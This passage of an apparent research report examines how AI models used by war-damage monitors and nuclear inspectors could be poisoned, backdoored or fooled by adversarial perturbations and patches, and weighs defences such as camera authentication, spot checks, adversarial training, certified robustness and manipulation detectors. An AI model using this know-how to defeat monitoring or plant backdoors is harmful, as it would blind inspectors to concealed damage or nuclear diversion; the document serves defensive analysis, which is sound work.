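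Vaidyanathan and Danet (2022), in *Detecting trojans in satellite imagery AI applications*, report a better result, with a method that identifies backdoored land-use models with 89% accuracy. That may still be too low for routine screening. If one downloaded model in 100 had a backdoor, and the method was right 89% of the time on both clean and backdoored models, only about one alarm in 13 would be real. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) proposes a check for pretrained encoders that examines images as they arrive and doesn't need the training data, which users of downloaded models seldom have. *AutoDetect* (2025) looks for poisoned images in the training data of military object detectors.

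People can find crude poisoning by looking at a random sample of the training images. If 10% have a white square and an obviously wrong label, checking 50 images gives a 99.5% chance of seeing at least one. At 1%, the chance is 39%. This check would have exposed most of the satellite attacks described above, since they poisoned 10% or 30% of the data and changed the labels. It wouldn't work against pictures like those of Guo and colleagues, which look natural and have correct descriptions.

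### Where monitoring projects are exposed

Some monitors train models on labels from volunteers they have never met. Amnesty International asked volunteers to label satellite images of Darfur, and Cornebise and colleagues (2018) used the labels to train a model to find destroyed villages. People working for one of the parties could join an open project like this. Suppose a project shows each image to three volunteers chosen at random and takes the majority answer. An attacker with 5% of the accounts would control the label on 0.7% of the images, and one with 20% would control it on about 10%. Volunteers can't add a trigger to the images, but they could use a feature that is already there, for example by marking burnt villages as intact whenever the houses have a certain type of roof.

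Shared labels carry a different risk, because many teams train on the same UNOSAT damage points or the same copy of xBD. Ruins are rare in such data, so an attacker would need to change very little of it. In Aleppo, where 2.8% of the squares contained a destroyed building, adding a trigger to a tenth of the ruins and relabelling them as intact would affect only 0.28% of the data. Someone who checked 50 random squares would have a 13% chance of seeing an altered one. Apart from the failed attack by Lanier and colleagues, the satellite experiments poisoned at least 10% of the images, so they don't show whether so small a share would be enough. UNOSAT's analysts also choose the labels, so an outsider would have to get into their systems or tamper with a copy.

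Small teams depend on outsiders for models as well as labels. Islam and colleagues gave their attacker full control of training because small companies and local agencies may pay a contractor to train their models and check only the accuracy of the result. Many human rights groups have even less computing power than these organizations. The usual alternative is to start from a large company's pretrained model, as the Gaza damage model did with DINOv3. A well-known company has a reputation to protect, but anyone can upload an altered copy of its model to a sharing site, so it matters where a team downloads the file.

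A project may also get all its images from one company, as the Sudan fire system does from Planet Labs. The same manipulation could then affect both the training and test images, and the test would not reveal it. Images from a second supplier would provide an independent check, but many small projects can't afford them.

Making the training data in-house prevents some of these attacks. For example, VFRAME trains munitions detectors partly on synthetic images, which outsiders cannot relabel. Rendering software places each object in the scene, so it can also produce the labels automatically. But a team that makes its images with a downloaded generator depends on an outside supplier again. *Backdoors in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) treats backdoored generators as a threat to synthetic training data. An in-house dataset also does not protect against a backdoor in the pretrained model or a dishonest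 employee.

There seems to be no publicly known case of anyone poisoning a conflict monitor's or arms inspectorate's model. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a study from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, describes four main cases: Microsoft's Tay chatbot, manipulation of Wikipedia and a large public image collection, a network of Russian-linked websites, and a research exercise on drug dosing. The Russian-linked network placed manipulated material in Wikipedia, where AI developers may collect it. This suggests that parties to a conflict could reach training data through public sources. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that monitors' models are clean, because a backdoor does nothing unusual until someone uses the trigger. If a model then missed a destroyed village, the monitor would probably attribute the miss to ordinary error.

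## Tests on nuclear safeguards and test-ban data

Safeguards are inspections and measurements used to verify that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies them worldwide, and in the European Union it works alongside Euratom, whose inspectors belong to the European Commission. Unlike most war monitors, these inspectorates install their own cameras, know what each building should contain and have a legal right to enter it. But the state under inspection may be the adversary, and it controls the site, the staff and most of the other instruments.

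### How inspectors use AI now

In 2025, the IAEA maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The cameras record what happens between inspections, and inspectors later have to review the footage. At some facilities, reviewing one month of video takes several person-days on average, according to *Deep Learning Techniques To Increase Productivity Of Safeguards Surveillance Review*.

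Inspectors have usually relied on motion detection to find the relevant parts of surveillance footage, but it also picks up ordinary work. *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System* (Thomas, Pollack and colleagues, 2024) describes IAEA models that recognise one activity, the transfer of casks of spent fuel from cooling ponds to dry storage at Canadian-designed CANDU power plants. Servers run the models on footage sent by the cameras, and the review software flags the results for inspectors to interpret. In tests, the models were far more accurate than motion detection. The software can also fill in a report template with the activities it finds, which saves time but might make an inspector less inclined to look for others.

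The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has developed a more general tool. Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues (2026) tested it with both inspectorates and describe it in *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance*. Because plants differ so much, inspectors train a separate model for each camera and area of interest. Each one combines a general pretrained vision model with a small classifier that makes a yes-or-no decision about the activity being monitored. To reduce labelling, the software chooses the most useful images for the inspector to label and extends those labels to similar images.

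Euratom inspectors are now adopting the tool across the EU. In an example from the Joint Research Centre's *The JRC explains* (2026), it cut the number of events needing close review over six months from 700 to 11, or by 98%. The centre says the tool still spots everything that matters. This reduction isn't evidence that it does, because missing relevant events would reduce the number even further.

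According to the IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, a report on a January 2025 workshop with 30 outside experts, AI already helps review footage but cannot replace inspectors or recommend safeguards conclusions. The report also calls for people to check the quality of AI outputs as long as a system is in use. These rules leave findings of compliance to people, but a model used for triage still influences which events an inspector examines closely.

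The next models may depend less on training at each plant. In *FatCat*, Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues (2026) tried multimodal foundation models, which work with pictures and text, so that an inspector can describe in words what to look for. During a training exercise, the team processed images overnight and showed participants the results on the last day. Such models would save inspectors labelling work but make inspectorates more dependent on models that others have trained.

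### How much a spot check can find

In the Euratom example, the tool left 689 events unflagged. Suppose the model missed one relevant event among them, either by mistake or because of an attack. If an inspector examines 69 of the 689 at random, the chance of finding it is 69 / 689, or about 10%.

If the model has missed several relevant events, the chance of finding at least one is

P = 1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k)

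N is the number of unflagged events, m is the number of those that are relevant, and k is the number the inspector checks. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The table assumes that nobody checks the other unflagged events and that the inspector recognises every relevant event they check.

| Unflagged events checked | Total reviewed, with the 11 flagged | Chance of finding the only missed event | Chance of finding at least one of 3 | Chance of finding at least one of 10 |
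|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69 | 80 of 700 | 10% | 27% | 65% |
| 138 | 149 of 700 | 20% | 49% | 89% |
| 345 | 356 of 700 | 50% | 88% | 99.9% |
| 621 | 632 of 700 | 90% | 99.9% | almost 100% |

Checking 69 events keeps most of the labour saving and would probably reveal a model that often fails. But it is a weak defence against someone who needs to hide only one event. Inspectors would have to review 632 of the original 700 events to have a 90% chance of finding that one, so the tool would save them little work.

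A check that finds nothing is also weak evidence about a single plant. If 27 of the 690 events were relevant, a sample of 69 would miss all of them about 5% of the time. If inspectors made the same check on 100 similar sets of footage and again found nothing, they could be 95% confident that the average miss rate was below about one in 2,300 unflagged events. But a low average would do little to rule out the possibility that a state had concentrated its effort on one camera for one afternoon.

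Spot checks work better when a diversion takes several steps. If a state had to hide seven separate movements, and each had a 10% chance of being in the sample, inspectors would have a 52% chance (1 − 0.9⁷) of seeing at least one. A state that feared the consequences of discovery might not accept even the 10% risk from a single movement. Spot checks can deter a state only if it cannot predict which events inspectors will choose.

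Other evidence can make the same amount of checking more effective. If a radiation reading showed that something had happened during a period containing 100 of the unflagged events, checking 69 of them would have a 69% chance of finding it. This works only if the state can't also falsify the radiation reading.

Laboratory validation can't replace these checks. As *Testing and Evaluation of Data Analytic Approaches* (2023) explains, developers usually set aside a random part of their data and test the finished model on it. This test estimates how often the model misses events in ordinary footage, but an attacker would try to produce footage unlike anything in the test set.

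### Attacks on images of uranium cylinders

Enrichment plants receive uranium as uranium hexafluoride in large steel cylinders. Inspectors count the cylinders because an undeclared one could supply undeclared enrichment. A model that identifies cylinders on video could save inspectors a lot of time, but an adversarial attack might cause it to miss one.

In *Deep Deception*, a Sandia National Laboratories report, Farley and Katinas attacked a highly accurate model of this kind. They used images from Limbo, a database that shows the cylinders in various positions among other objects. They altered some of the images with the Carlini-Wagner method, which searches for the smallest change that produces the wrong answer. The model misclassified every altered image, although the changes were invisible to the human eye. They also succeeded with images containing more than one target object.

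The method sets no limit on the size of the change, which makes the 100% success rate less surprising. It matters more that the changes were invisible, because an inspector looking at the altered image would have no reason to suspect it. The method needs white-box access, which a state under inspection would not normally have.

In *Deep Deception*, an earlier presentation from Sandia, Farley, Gastelum and Shead (2022) used the same method to make a model misclassify a cooling tower and label something else as one. The first error could hide a sign of nuclear activity in a satellite image, while the second could send analysts to examine a harmless site.

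Farley and Katinas also demonstrated a way to detect such attacks using the fast Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves, from broad ones that span the whole picture to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. Most of an ordinary photograph's content is in the broad waves. A perturbation calculated pixel by pixel often adds more fine detail than a camera would normally produce, and the transform can reveal this excess.

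For example, a row of eight pixels, each with a brightness of 0.50, contains no fine waves. If an attacker adds 0.01 to every second pixel and subtracts 0.01 from the others, the average stays at 0.50 and the row looks the same. But the height of the finest wave rises from zero to 0.01, which software can easily measure.

Real footage is harder to check because camera noise and sharp edges also contain fine waves. If 1,400 cameras each recorded an image every ten minutes, they would produce about 200,000 images a day, and a check that wrongly flagged one in 1,000 would raise about 200 false alarms a day. An attacker who expected the check could also use smoother changes, such as the artificial fog in the land-use tests.

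Both Sandia experiments tested only the models, using image files that the researchers could edit freely. In a full inspection, a state would have to get altered images past an authenticated camera, and inspectors could compare the footage with seals, radiation readings and the plant's own records.

### Authenticated cameras

Inspectorates protect their footage mainly by authentication, checking that it came from the right camera at the right time and that nobody has changed it. The camera uses a secret key to calculate a digital signature from each image. If anyone then changes even one pixel, the signature no longer matches, so authentication detects invisible perturbations as easily as crude forgeries, and it doesn't need AI. Signing the time together with the image also prevents anyone from passing off old footage as live.

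A camera's digital signature can be trusted only if the camera itself is secure. The IAEA says its current cameras have three layers of cryptographic protection and sit inside housings designed to show signs of tampering. A secure core also protects the electronics and optical sensor, so that an intruder can't easily insert a false picture before the camera signs it.

In some places, cameras can't digitally sign their images. In 2014, Rocchi of the IAEA gave the example of hot cells, heavily shielded rooms where operators handle very radioactive material. Analogue cameras can work there, but digital signatures can't protect their signal on its way out. The agency had begun testing a chip that detects changes to the wiring. Such a chip might reveal that someone had cut into the cable, but it wouldn't verify each image as a signature does.

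A valid signature proves that the camera recorded the image, but not that the scene was genuine. Plant staff could still block the view, move material in an ordinary-looking container or place a misleading pattern on an object. With a fixed indoor camera, an attacker would avoid some of the problems that made the printed patches fail in the outdoor tests, because the distance, angle and lighting hardly change. But the attacker would probably have to design the pattern without access to the AI model that analyzes the footage. The pattern would also stay in the authenticated footage, where an inspector might notice it years later.

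Signatures also do not protect against an intruder who changes the images after inspectors have verified them, or who tampers with the model. Euratom's inspectors train models on their own footage in a secure environment, which makes it hard for outsiders to alter labels or images. But many cameras may share one pretrained vision model, and a backdoor in it could affect all of them.

### How many sensors must be authentic?

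Nuclear plant operators measure temperatures, flows, vibration and radiation for their own purposes, using many more instruments than inspectors could install themselves. Inspectors would like to use these readings, but the operator could falsify them.

In *Machine Learning Approaches to Detect Safeguards-Relevant Activities and Spoofing in Facility Operations*, Grimes, Otto and Wilson (2022) worked with example data from a nuclear facility. They first developed an algorithm to recognise the traces that certain operations leave in instrument readings. They then used machine learning to estimate how hard it would be to hide those traces by falsifying data, assuming that inspectors had authenticated some of the instruments. A forger would have to make the false readings agree with the authentic ones as well as with each other.

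No single number of authenticated sensors is enough for every plant, because it depends on how closely the readings are linked. A simple case is the heat that cooling water carries away:

power = flow × heat capacity × temperature rise

If 1,000 kilograms of water pass each second and warm by 30°C, the power is 1,000 × 4.2 × 30 = 126,000 kilowatts, or 126 megawatts. An operator could report only 100 megawatts by leaving the flow reading unchanged and reporting a temperature rise of 23.8°C. The true flow reading would then be consistent with the false temperature and power readings. Authenticating the flow meter alone wouldn't expose the forgery, but authenticating the thermometers as well would, because the flow and temperature rise determine the power.

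More generally, if a plant has n readings linked by r independent equations, n − r well-chosen authentic readings can determine all the others. With 50 readings and 40 independent equations, ten authentic readings could be enough. But ten thermometers at the same point in a pipe would provide only one useful reading.

Measurement errors can hide small falsifications. If the flow and the temperature rise could each be wrong by 2%, the calculated power could be wrong by about 4%, or 5 megawatts. A false report within that margin would pass, and such falsifications might add up over a long period. In a real plant, a model may also have to learn from past data how the readings are related. If the operator had already falsified those data, the model could accept the forgery as normal.

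Plachinda and Reyes (2022), in *Exploiting Internet of Things (IoT) Data Streams*, warn that an intruder could intercept safeguards data sent remotely to the inspectorate and alter them so that a model's predictions no longer match what the plant is doing. A state could use this to hide a diversion of nuclear material. Plachinda and Reyes propose a testbed combining physical equipment and software to study the threat. The danger is greatest for instruments that don't digitally sign their readings, because signing data at the sensor would expose later changes.

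*Data Security Challenges in the Integration of IIoT and AI* (El-Khatib and Madani, 2026) considers similar attacks on nuclear plant operations. In one scenario, false temperature or pressure readings during an emergency delay the operators' response. In another, someone alters maintenance records before developers train a model on them, and the model learns to treat early signs of a fault as harmless. Both scenarios are hypothetical and were not tested in experiments. They also assume that the operator is the victim and would want to find the false data. In safeguards, the operator may be the forger, with years of genuine readings to imitate and access to every instrument that inspectors haven't secured.

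### Satellite images and public sources

Inspectors have less control over evidence from outside a plant. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024) reports that the IAEA acquired 1,768 satellite images in 2023, so the 2025 total was more than 50% higher. Analysts compare images from different dates to look for new construction, and can use plumes from cooling towers to help estimate how much a facility is operating. Parada and colleagues expect AI to help process these images in the near term.

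They also warn that states could use AI to forge satellite images, either to hide their own activities or to incriminate another state. Such alterations don't require AI. A Swedish state agency once edited aerial photographs to cover a government organisation's headquarters with trees and fields. The IAEA may accept images and other information from its member states, but assesses them before relying on them.

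The agency also collects scientific papers, news and other public material with software that searches the web continuously. It has built a prototype that ranks new documents by relevance and sorts them by stage of the nuclear fuel cycle. Because anyone can publish material that the software may collect, a state could try to bury a revealing paper under many plausible but irrelevant ones. The authentication that protects camera footage would not prevent this. Human analysts validate the material before the agency combines it with other information, but they could miss the buried paper.

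### Telling explosions from earthquakes

Test-ban monitoring relies heavily on seismic stations, which record ground vibrations. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty provides for 170 of them, along with stations that record sound in the air and sea or sample the air for radioactive material. A classifier can help distinguish explosions from earthquakes, which are far more common.

Kharita, Denolle and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration of Machine Learning Methods to Seismic Event Discrimination*, measured how well models classify seismic events without an attacker. They used about 200,000 recordings of more than 70,000 events from the US Pacific Northwest. The models sorted recordings into earthquakes, explosions, noise and "surface events" such as landslides and avalanches. On a test set with equal numbers of each, the two best models were 92% and 94% accurate. Both used spectrograms,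 which are pictures of how a signal's frequencies change over time.

Some of the apparent errors were mistakes in the catalogue's labels. Kharita and colleagues asked experienced analysts to re-examine some of the events on which the recommended model confidently disagreed with the catalogue. They estimate that the catalogue has the wrong label for 0.3–6% of explosions, 0.2–5% of earthquakes and 1.5–8.4% of surface events. The upper estimates are close to the share of events on which the model confidently disagreed, so using them amounts to assuming that the model was right in nearly all of those cases.

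Six analysts reviewed 17 events recorded as explosions that the model had confidently rejected at more than two stations. They unanimously judged five to be earthquakes and four to be explosions, but were divided or considered other causes for the remaining eight. A test of an attack on such a model would have to allow for this uncertainty, since some of the recorded labels are probably wrong.

Because explosions are rare, a model can raise many false alarms, as it can on damage maps, where ruins are rare. In a larger test, the model recognised about 84% of 3,490 explosions, or roughly 2,900. It classified 87% of 33,719 earthquakes correctly but misclassified the other 4,528, mostly as explosions, which produced more than 2,200 false alarms.

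These figures cover small earthquakes and quarry blasts recorded nearby, not nuclear tests, and they do not measure resistance to attack. The models became much less confident when signals were weak or came from more than about 60 kilometres away, but test-ban stations often have to detect events at far greater distances. One result suggests a vulnerability. In a simpler type of model, the hour of the day was among the most useful clues because quarries usually blast during the day. Anyone who sets off an explosion can choose the hour, so a model meant to withstand deception should not rely on it.

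Using several stations makes the classification harder to manipulate than using one. Kharita and colleagues combine stations by averaging the probabilities that the model gives for each type of event. If the model gives a 90% probability of an explosion at each of ten stations, an attacker who reduces one of them to zero lowers the average only to 81%. To bring the average below 50%, the attacker would have to reduce five of the ten to zero.

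The arrival times of the waves provide another check that doesn't depend on the classifier. An event has four unknowns (latitude, longitude, depth and time), and each station provides one arrival time. Four suitably placed stations are therefore usually enough to locate and time the event, and any others can be used to check the result. Waves travelling at 6 kilometres a second take 10 seconds to reach a station 60 kilometres away and 50 seconds to reach one 300 kilometres away, so someone faking an event's location would have to shift the records at many stations, each by a different, precisely calculated amount. Data from a few untouched stations in other countries could expose the forgery.

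This protection is strongest when the model's errors at different stations are independent, but in practice they are only partly so. The model was right about 84% of individual earthquake recordings, and each earthquake had just over three recordings on average. With three fully independent recordings, a majority vote would be right about 93% of the time, but the model reached only 87% when it combined stations. An earthquake can look unusual at every station, and the model may repeat its mistake on each recording. Muffling an explosion underground would likewise weaken the signal at every station.

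An attacker might also alter all the stations' records at the data centre. Signing each record at the station, as safeguards cameras do with images, would make such changes detectable. If different parties held the signing keys, an intruder who stole one key couldn't forge the whole network's records.

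## How well defences have held up in tests

Short, La Pay and Gandhi (2019), at Sandia National Laboratories, looked for a defence against adversarial examples that they could recommend. For *Defending Against Adversarial Examples*, they surveyed 12 papers and tested the most effective methods on a model that labelled small photographs with 92% accuracy. Three attacks cut the model's accuracy to between 11% and 47%, and the researchers found no defence that reliably stopped a wide range of attacks. They advised developers to avoid machine learning where someone may tamper with the inputs, or to train the model on attacked images if they had to use it. Monitors can hardly follow the first recommendation, because the parties they watch often have a reason to tamper. Some newer defences do better, but their results depend on how much the attacker in the test knew about the defence.

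### Attacks designed around the defence

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how it works. Without such an attack, a test can make a weak defence look strong. For example, a defence might round every pixel to one of eight brightness levels. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and a standard attack can't use it to decide which pixels to change. But the adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker who knows about the rounding can find them by calculating gradients as if the rounding weren't there.

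Many published defences have failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat a specific defence. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts that seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018 relied on hiding the gradient, and that adaptive attacks defeated all seven. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues bypassed thirteen more, even though the developers had tried to test them against adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, so testers can't rely on a standard program. Even so, *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020) documents an attack that took two and a half hours to develop from the first look at the defence's code.

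Testers also have to combine the results of different attacks image by image, counting the model as fooled if any attack succeeds. If two attacks each fool a model on 40% of images, with no overlap, an attacker who can try both will succeed on 80%. Reporting only one attack's success rate would halve the apparent risk.

A party to a war seldom knows a monitor's system as well as an adaptive test assumes, so the test measures the worst case. A defence that fails it may still stop a less informed attacker, but only while the defence's design stays secret. In *Position Paper*, also from Sandia, Wendt compares the state of these defences with the early years of email spam and cybersecurity, when attackers overcame nearly every defence. Defenders in both fields eventually built up partial measures that together stop many attacks, and Wendt expects the same here rather than a single solution.

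### Training on attacked images

In adversarial training, developers attack the model while they train it and teach it the correct answers for the attacked images. The training goal becomes

minimise over θ the average of [maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S]

The inner part of adversarial training is the attacker's problem from the theory section, and the outer part is ordinary training. If developers use a ten-step attack, each training step takes about eleven passes through the network instead of one.

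Training models to resist attacks has survived adaptive attacks better than most defences, but it makes models less accurate on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss for 186 models trained to resist attacks on everyday photographs. On ImageNet, a large collection of such photographs, the 30 resistant models averaged 73% accuracy on unaltered images and 47% under attack. Standard models with the same architectures scored 8.5 percentage points higher on the unaltered images. Across all four test settings, the average loss between models of exactly the same architecture ranged from 4 to 14 points. With the same limit on the attacker, it was about 8 points on a dataset with ten categories and 14 on one with a hundred. The loss may therefore be larger when models must make finer distinctions, which would be a problem for models that grade damage.

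When destruction is rare, a small loss of accuracy can produce many more false alarms. In Mueller and colleagues' example, a classifier wrongly flagged 15% of 99,000 intact squares. If adversarial training raised that share to 20%, analysts would have almost 5,000 more false alarms to check. No one seems to have published a measurement of how much adversarial training reduces the accuracy of a model that maps war damage.

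Other forms of adversarial training can lower accuracy on unaltered images by less. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) describes one for models that identify where a photograph was taken by matching it with pictures of known places, a task also involved in checking war footage. With this method, one model ranked the right place first for 47% of attacked photographs and lost 4.6 points of accuracy on unaltered ones. Ordinary adversarial training did better on attacked photographs only after it had lost 14.3 points on unaltered ones.

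The protection also depends on which attacks the developers prepared for. *Robust Image Classifiers Fail under Shifted Adversarial Perturbations* (Amerehi and Healy, 2025) found that models considered resistant to strong attacks fail when the type of perturbation changes. A damage-assessment model that has learned to ignore faint changes to every pixel may therefore still fail when someone adds artificial fog or a patch.

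### Cleaning the image first

Input filtering is meant to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the model. The simplest filters are JPEG compression and smoothing, which had mixed results against the artificial fog in the land-use tests.

Purification defences use a generative model to try to remove the adversarial perturbation from an image. DiffPure, the best-known version, adds random noise to the image, then runs an image generator that removes noise, aiming to remove the perturbation too. According to *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), attackers can break this defence by calculating gradients through the whole chain of denoising steps. Those calculations are demanding and the random noise makes the results hard to interpret, which has made purification look stronger than it is. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a thorough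 set of experiments that found its benefits had been overestimated.

*Dual Domain Adversarial Purification for Robust Remote Sensing* (2026) combines purification of overhead images with a second step that switches off the parts of the classifier an attack seems to have disturbed. It reports better resistance than comparable defences on the UCM and AID land-use datasets, with several networks and types of attack. For damage mapping, a test would also have to check what purification does to images of real ruins. The generator used for purification moves each image towards the kind it learned from. If it learned mostly from intact towns, it might make rubble look more like a roof, and so hide damage even when there was no attack.

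### Defences for an aerial car detector

Most of these methods need far more labelled images than a small monitoring team has. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) compared defences for a car detector using only 780 training images. The images came from the side street where Du and colleagues had tested their roof patches. Adversarial training was highly unstable and gave bad results in every setting.

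The team's own method, also called ARMOR, puts patches of random noise on the cars in the training images and blacks out everything outside the labelled boxes. The detector has to learn to recognise cars with partly covered roofs, without relying on the surroundings. Blacking out the background also taught it to mistake ordinary background for cars, so the last phase of training restores the background. The table gives the detector's average confidence in the cars, where 0.5 is the usual threshold for a detection.

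| Test | Original detector | Retrained on local images | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side street, no patch | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Side street, digital patch made for the original detector | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Side street, digital patch made for the detector under test | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Side street, printed patch made for the original detector | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Drone over a car park, no patch | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
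| Drone over a car park, digital patch made for the detector under test | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Moving toy cars, no patch | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Moving toy cars, printed patch made for the original detector | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.59 |

The filters did little better than retraining alone. JPEG compression worked against patches of random noise, but the attack patches had smooth shapes that survived it. A program meant to find and mask patches located only one of the two in an example image, and the detector still missed the car with that patch. With the older defences, the detector's average confidence was between 0.31 and 0.48 against the patch made for the original detector, and between 0.14 and 0.30 against one made for the retrained detector. The team didn't design patches against the filters, and such patches might have lowered these scores further.

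ARMOR's score of 0.62 also depends on the attack. Of the variations Wang and colleagues tried, the most damaging started from a random pattern instead of an existing patch and lowered the average to 0.48, so a determined attacker could make the detector miss some of the cars. In the test with toy cars, whose movement blurred the images, ARMOR lowered the score even when there was no patch, to 0.65 from the undefended detector's 0.92.

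A detector can sometimes still distinguish cars from their surroundings after an attack has lowered its confidence. Against a patch designed to fool it, the retrained detector's average confidence was only 0.14, but its average precision was still 0.95. It ranked nearly all the cars above everything else in the picture, so a much lower threshold would have recovered most of them with few false alarms. This result comes from 63 test images of one street. Across a whole city, a threshold that low would probably produce many false detections, but a monitor could lower it for a few places where it had other reasons to look.

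### What a mathematical guarantee covers

All these results leave open the possibility that a better attack exists. Certified robustness rules this out for changes below a certain size. The most widely used method, randomised smoothing, runs a classifier on many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and takes the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how much protection this gives. If the classifier gives the winning answer with probability p, no change with an L2 distance below

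R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. The guarantee works because an image and a slightly altered copy of it look much the same once both are covered in noise. A change of size r can lower the probability of the winning answer to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) at worst, which stays above one half until r reaches R.

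With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33, so

R = 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. If the attacker spreads a change equal to the guaranteed radius of 0.58 evenly over all of them, each value moves by 0.58 / √150,528 = 0.0015 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 0.4 of one level in an ordinary image file with 256 levels. Yu and colleagues' attack on change-detection models moved values by up to two levels. Doing that to every value in an image of this size gives an L2 distance of about 3, five times the guaranteed radius.

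More noise gives a larger radius only if the classifier can still recognise the scene. A σ of 0.25 means noise with a standard deviation of 64 grey levels, which could easily hide the texture of rubble. If that reduced p to 0.7, the radius would shrink to 0.13. On 49% of test images, Cohen and colleagues' classifier for everyday photographs was correct and provably stayed correct under any change smaller than 0.5. Smoothing also takes a lot of computing. Even if every noisy copy produces the same answer, a monitor needs about 300 copies to be 95% confident that p is at least 0.99.

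A printed patch falls far outside the guarantee, because large changes to even a few pixels produce a large L2 distance. Turning a single pixel from black to white gives a distance of √3 = 1.73, three times the radius in the example. A patch of 20 by 20 pixels that shifts every value by 0.5 gives a distance of 17. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) explains that ordinary Gaussian noise can only certify a region that extends equally far in every direction, whereas a patch needs a region that allows very large changes in one small area and none elsewhere. The model might still resist the patch, but the proof does not guarantee it. In Wang and colleagues' test, a smoothed detector's average confidence fell to 0.46 even with a patch of random noise.

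A robustness certificate guarantees that small changes to an image won't change the classifier's answer, but that answer can still be wrong. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes the Shadow Attack, which makes a change larger than the certified radius but hard for people to see. The altered image then gets its own mathematically valid certificate for the wrong answer. A monitor who took that certificate as evidence that the image was authentic would be misled.

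Some guarantees apply to patches. DetectorGuard uses a second model to mark where objects seem to be and checks whether the detector's boxes account for them. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), it was the first method with provable protection against patches that hide objects, and it reduced ordinary performance on everyday photographs and street scenes by less than 1%. The proof applies only to certain objects and a defined kind of attacker. A later method, ObjectSeeker, covers parts of the image in turn, so that at least one version should be free of the patch. Wang and colleagues report that it fails when patches are large or when there are several, and an army could easily use more than one.

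### Software that looks for altered images

A detector of altered images warns people not to trust a particular input, without changing the damage model. Zaveri and Maiya (2026) tested how well this works on satellite images in *Towards a Better Characterization of Adversarial Attacks in Geospatial Imagery*. Their benchmark covers changes made with generative AI, faint pixel perturbations, and adversarial patches. They tried 20 architectures, including conventional vision models, models pretrained on Earth-observation images, and vision-language models. Each had to tell authentic images from altered ones and name the kind of manipulation.

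Zaveri and Maiya found that images with faint pixel changes were the hardest to tell from authentic ones, whichever architecture they used. Generative changes and patches were generally easier to detect, as long as the test images resembled the training images. This is a problem for monitors because analysts can't see the faint changes themselves. Sensor noise and compression also change pixels slightly in authentic images. This may explain why faint changes are hard to detect, and it limits Sandia's Fourier check.

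The models also did worse on variants of the manipulations that weren't in their training data, and on images from other sources. Zaveri and Maiya conclude that a strong benchmark score doesn't necessarily mean reliable screening in practice. An attacker can choose a new method, and a war can force a monitor to use a new supplier's images, so both weaknesses are likely to matter at the same time. Geoawesome, a website about geospatial technology, adds that cropping, recompressing or taking a screenshot of an image can destroy the traces that detectors rely on. Images that reach a monitor through social media have often been altered in all three ways.

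Identifying the kind of manipulation would help an investigation, because a patch points to someone on the ground, while a pixel perturbation points to someone with access to the file. Zaveri and Maiya therefore compared single detectors that cover all three kinds with specialised ones. Running several specialised detectors together raises the false-alarm rate. If three detectors each wrongly flag 1% of authentic images, and their mistakes are independent, together they will wrongly flag almost 3%.

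Detectors are models too, so an attacker can target them directly. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) perturbs both real and generated images to mislead three detectors of AI-generated images. Deceiving a damage model and a detector at once is harder than deceiving either alone, but adaptive attacks have solved such problems before. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes that Carlini and Wagner used them to evade ten detection methods.

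The available test data also limit what can be measured. *Towards a satellite image manipulation and deepfake localization benchmark dataset* (Arndt, Varshney and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype of 60 images, half of them authentic and half altered by copying and pasting or with a generative model. Its masks show exactly where the changes are, so the set is useful for checking whether a detector locates the alterations correctly, but it is far too small to measure a low false-alarm rate. A detector that raised no false alarms on the 30 authentic images could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 authentic images with no false alarms.

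### Why most alarms would be false

Zaveri and Maiya used equal numbers of images in each class, which is a fair way to compare detectors, but altered images are probably rare in practice. Chapman, Tewkesbury and colleagues (2024), in *Satellite image manipulation detection in generative AI era*, cite the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency as acknowledging that people had used AI to manipulate satellite images maliciously, though the practice was not yet widespread. They expected it to spread.

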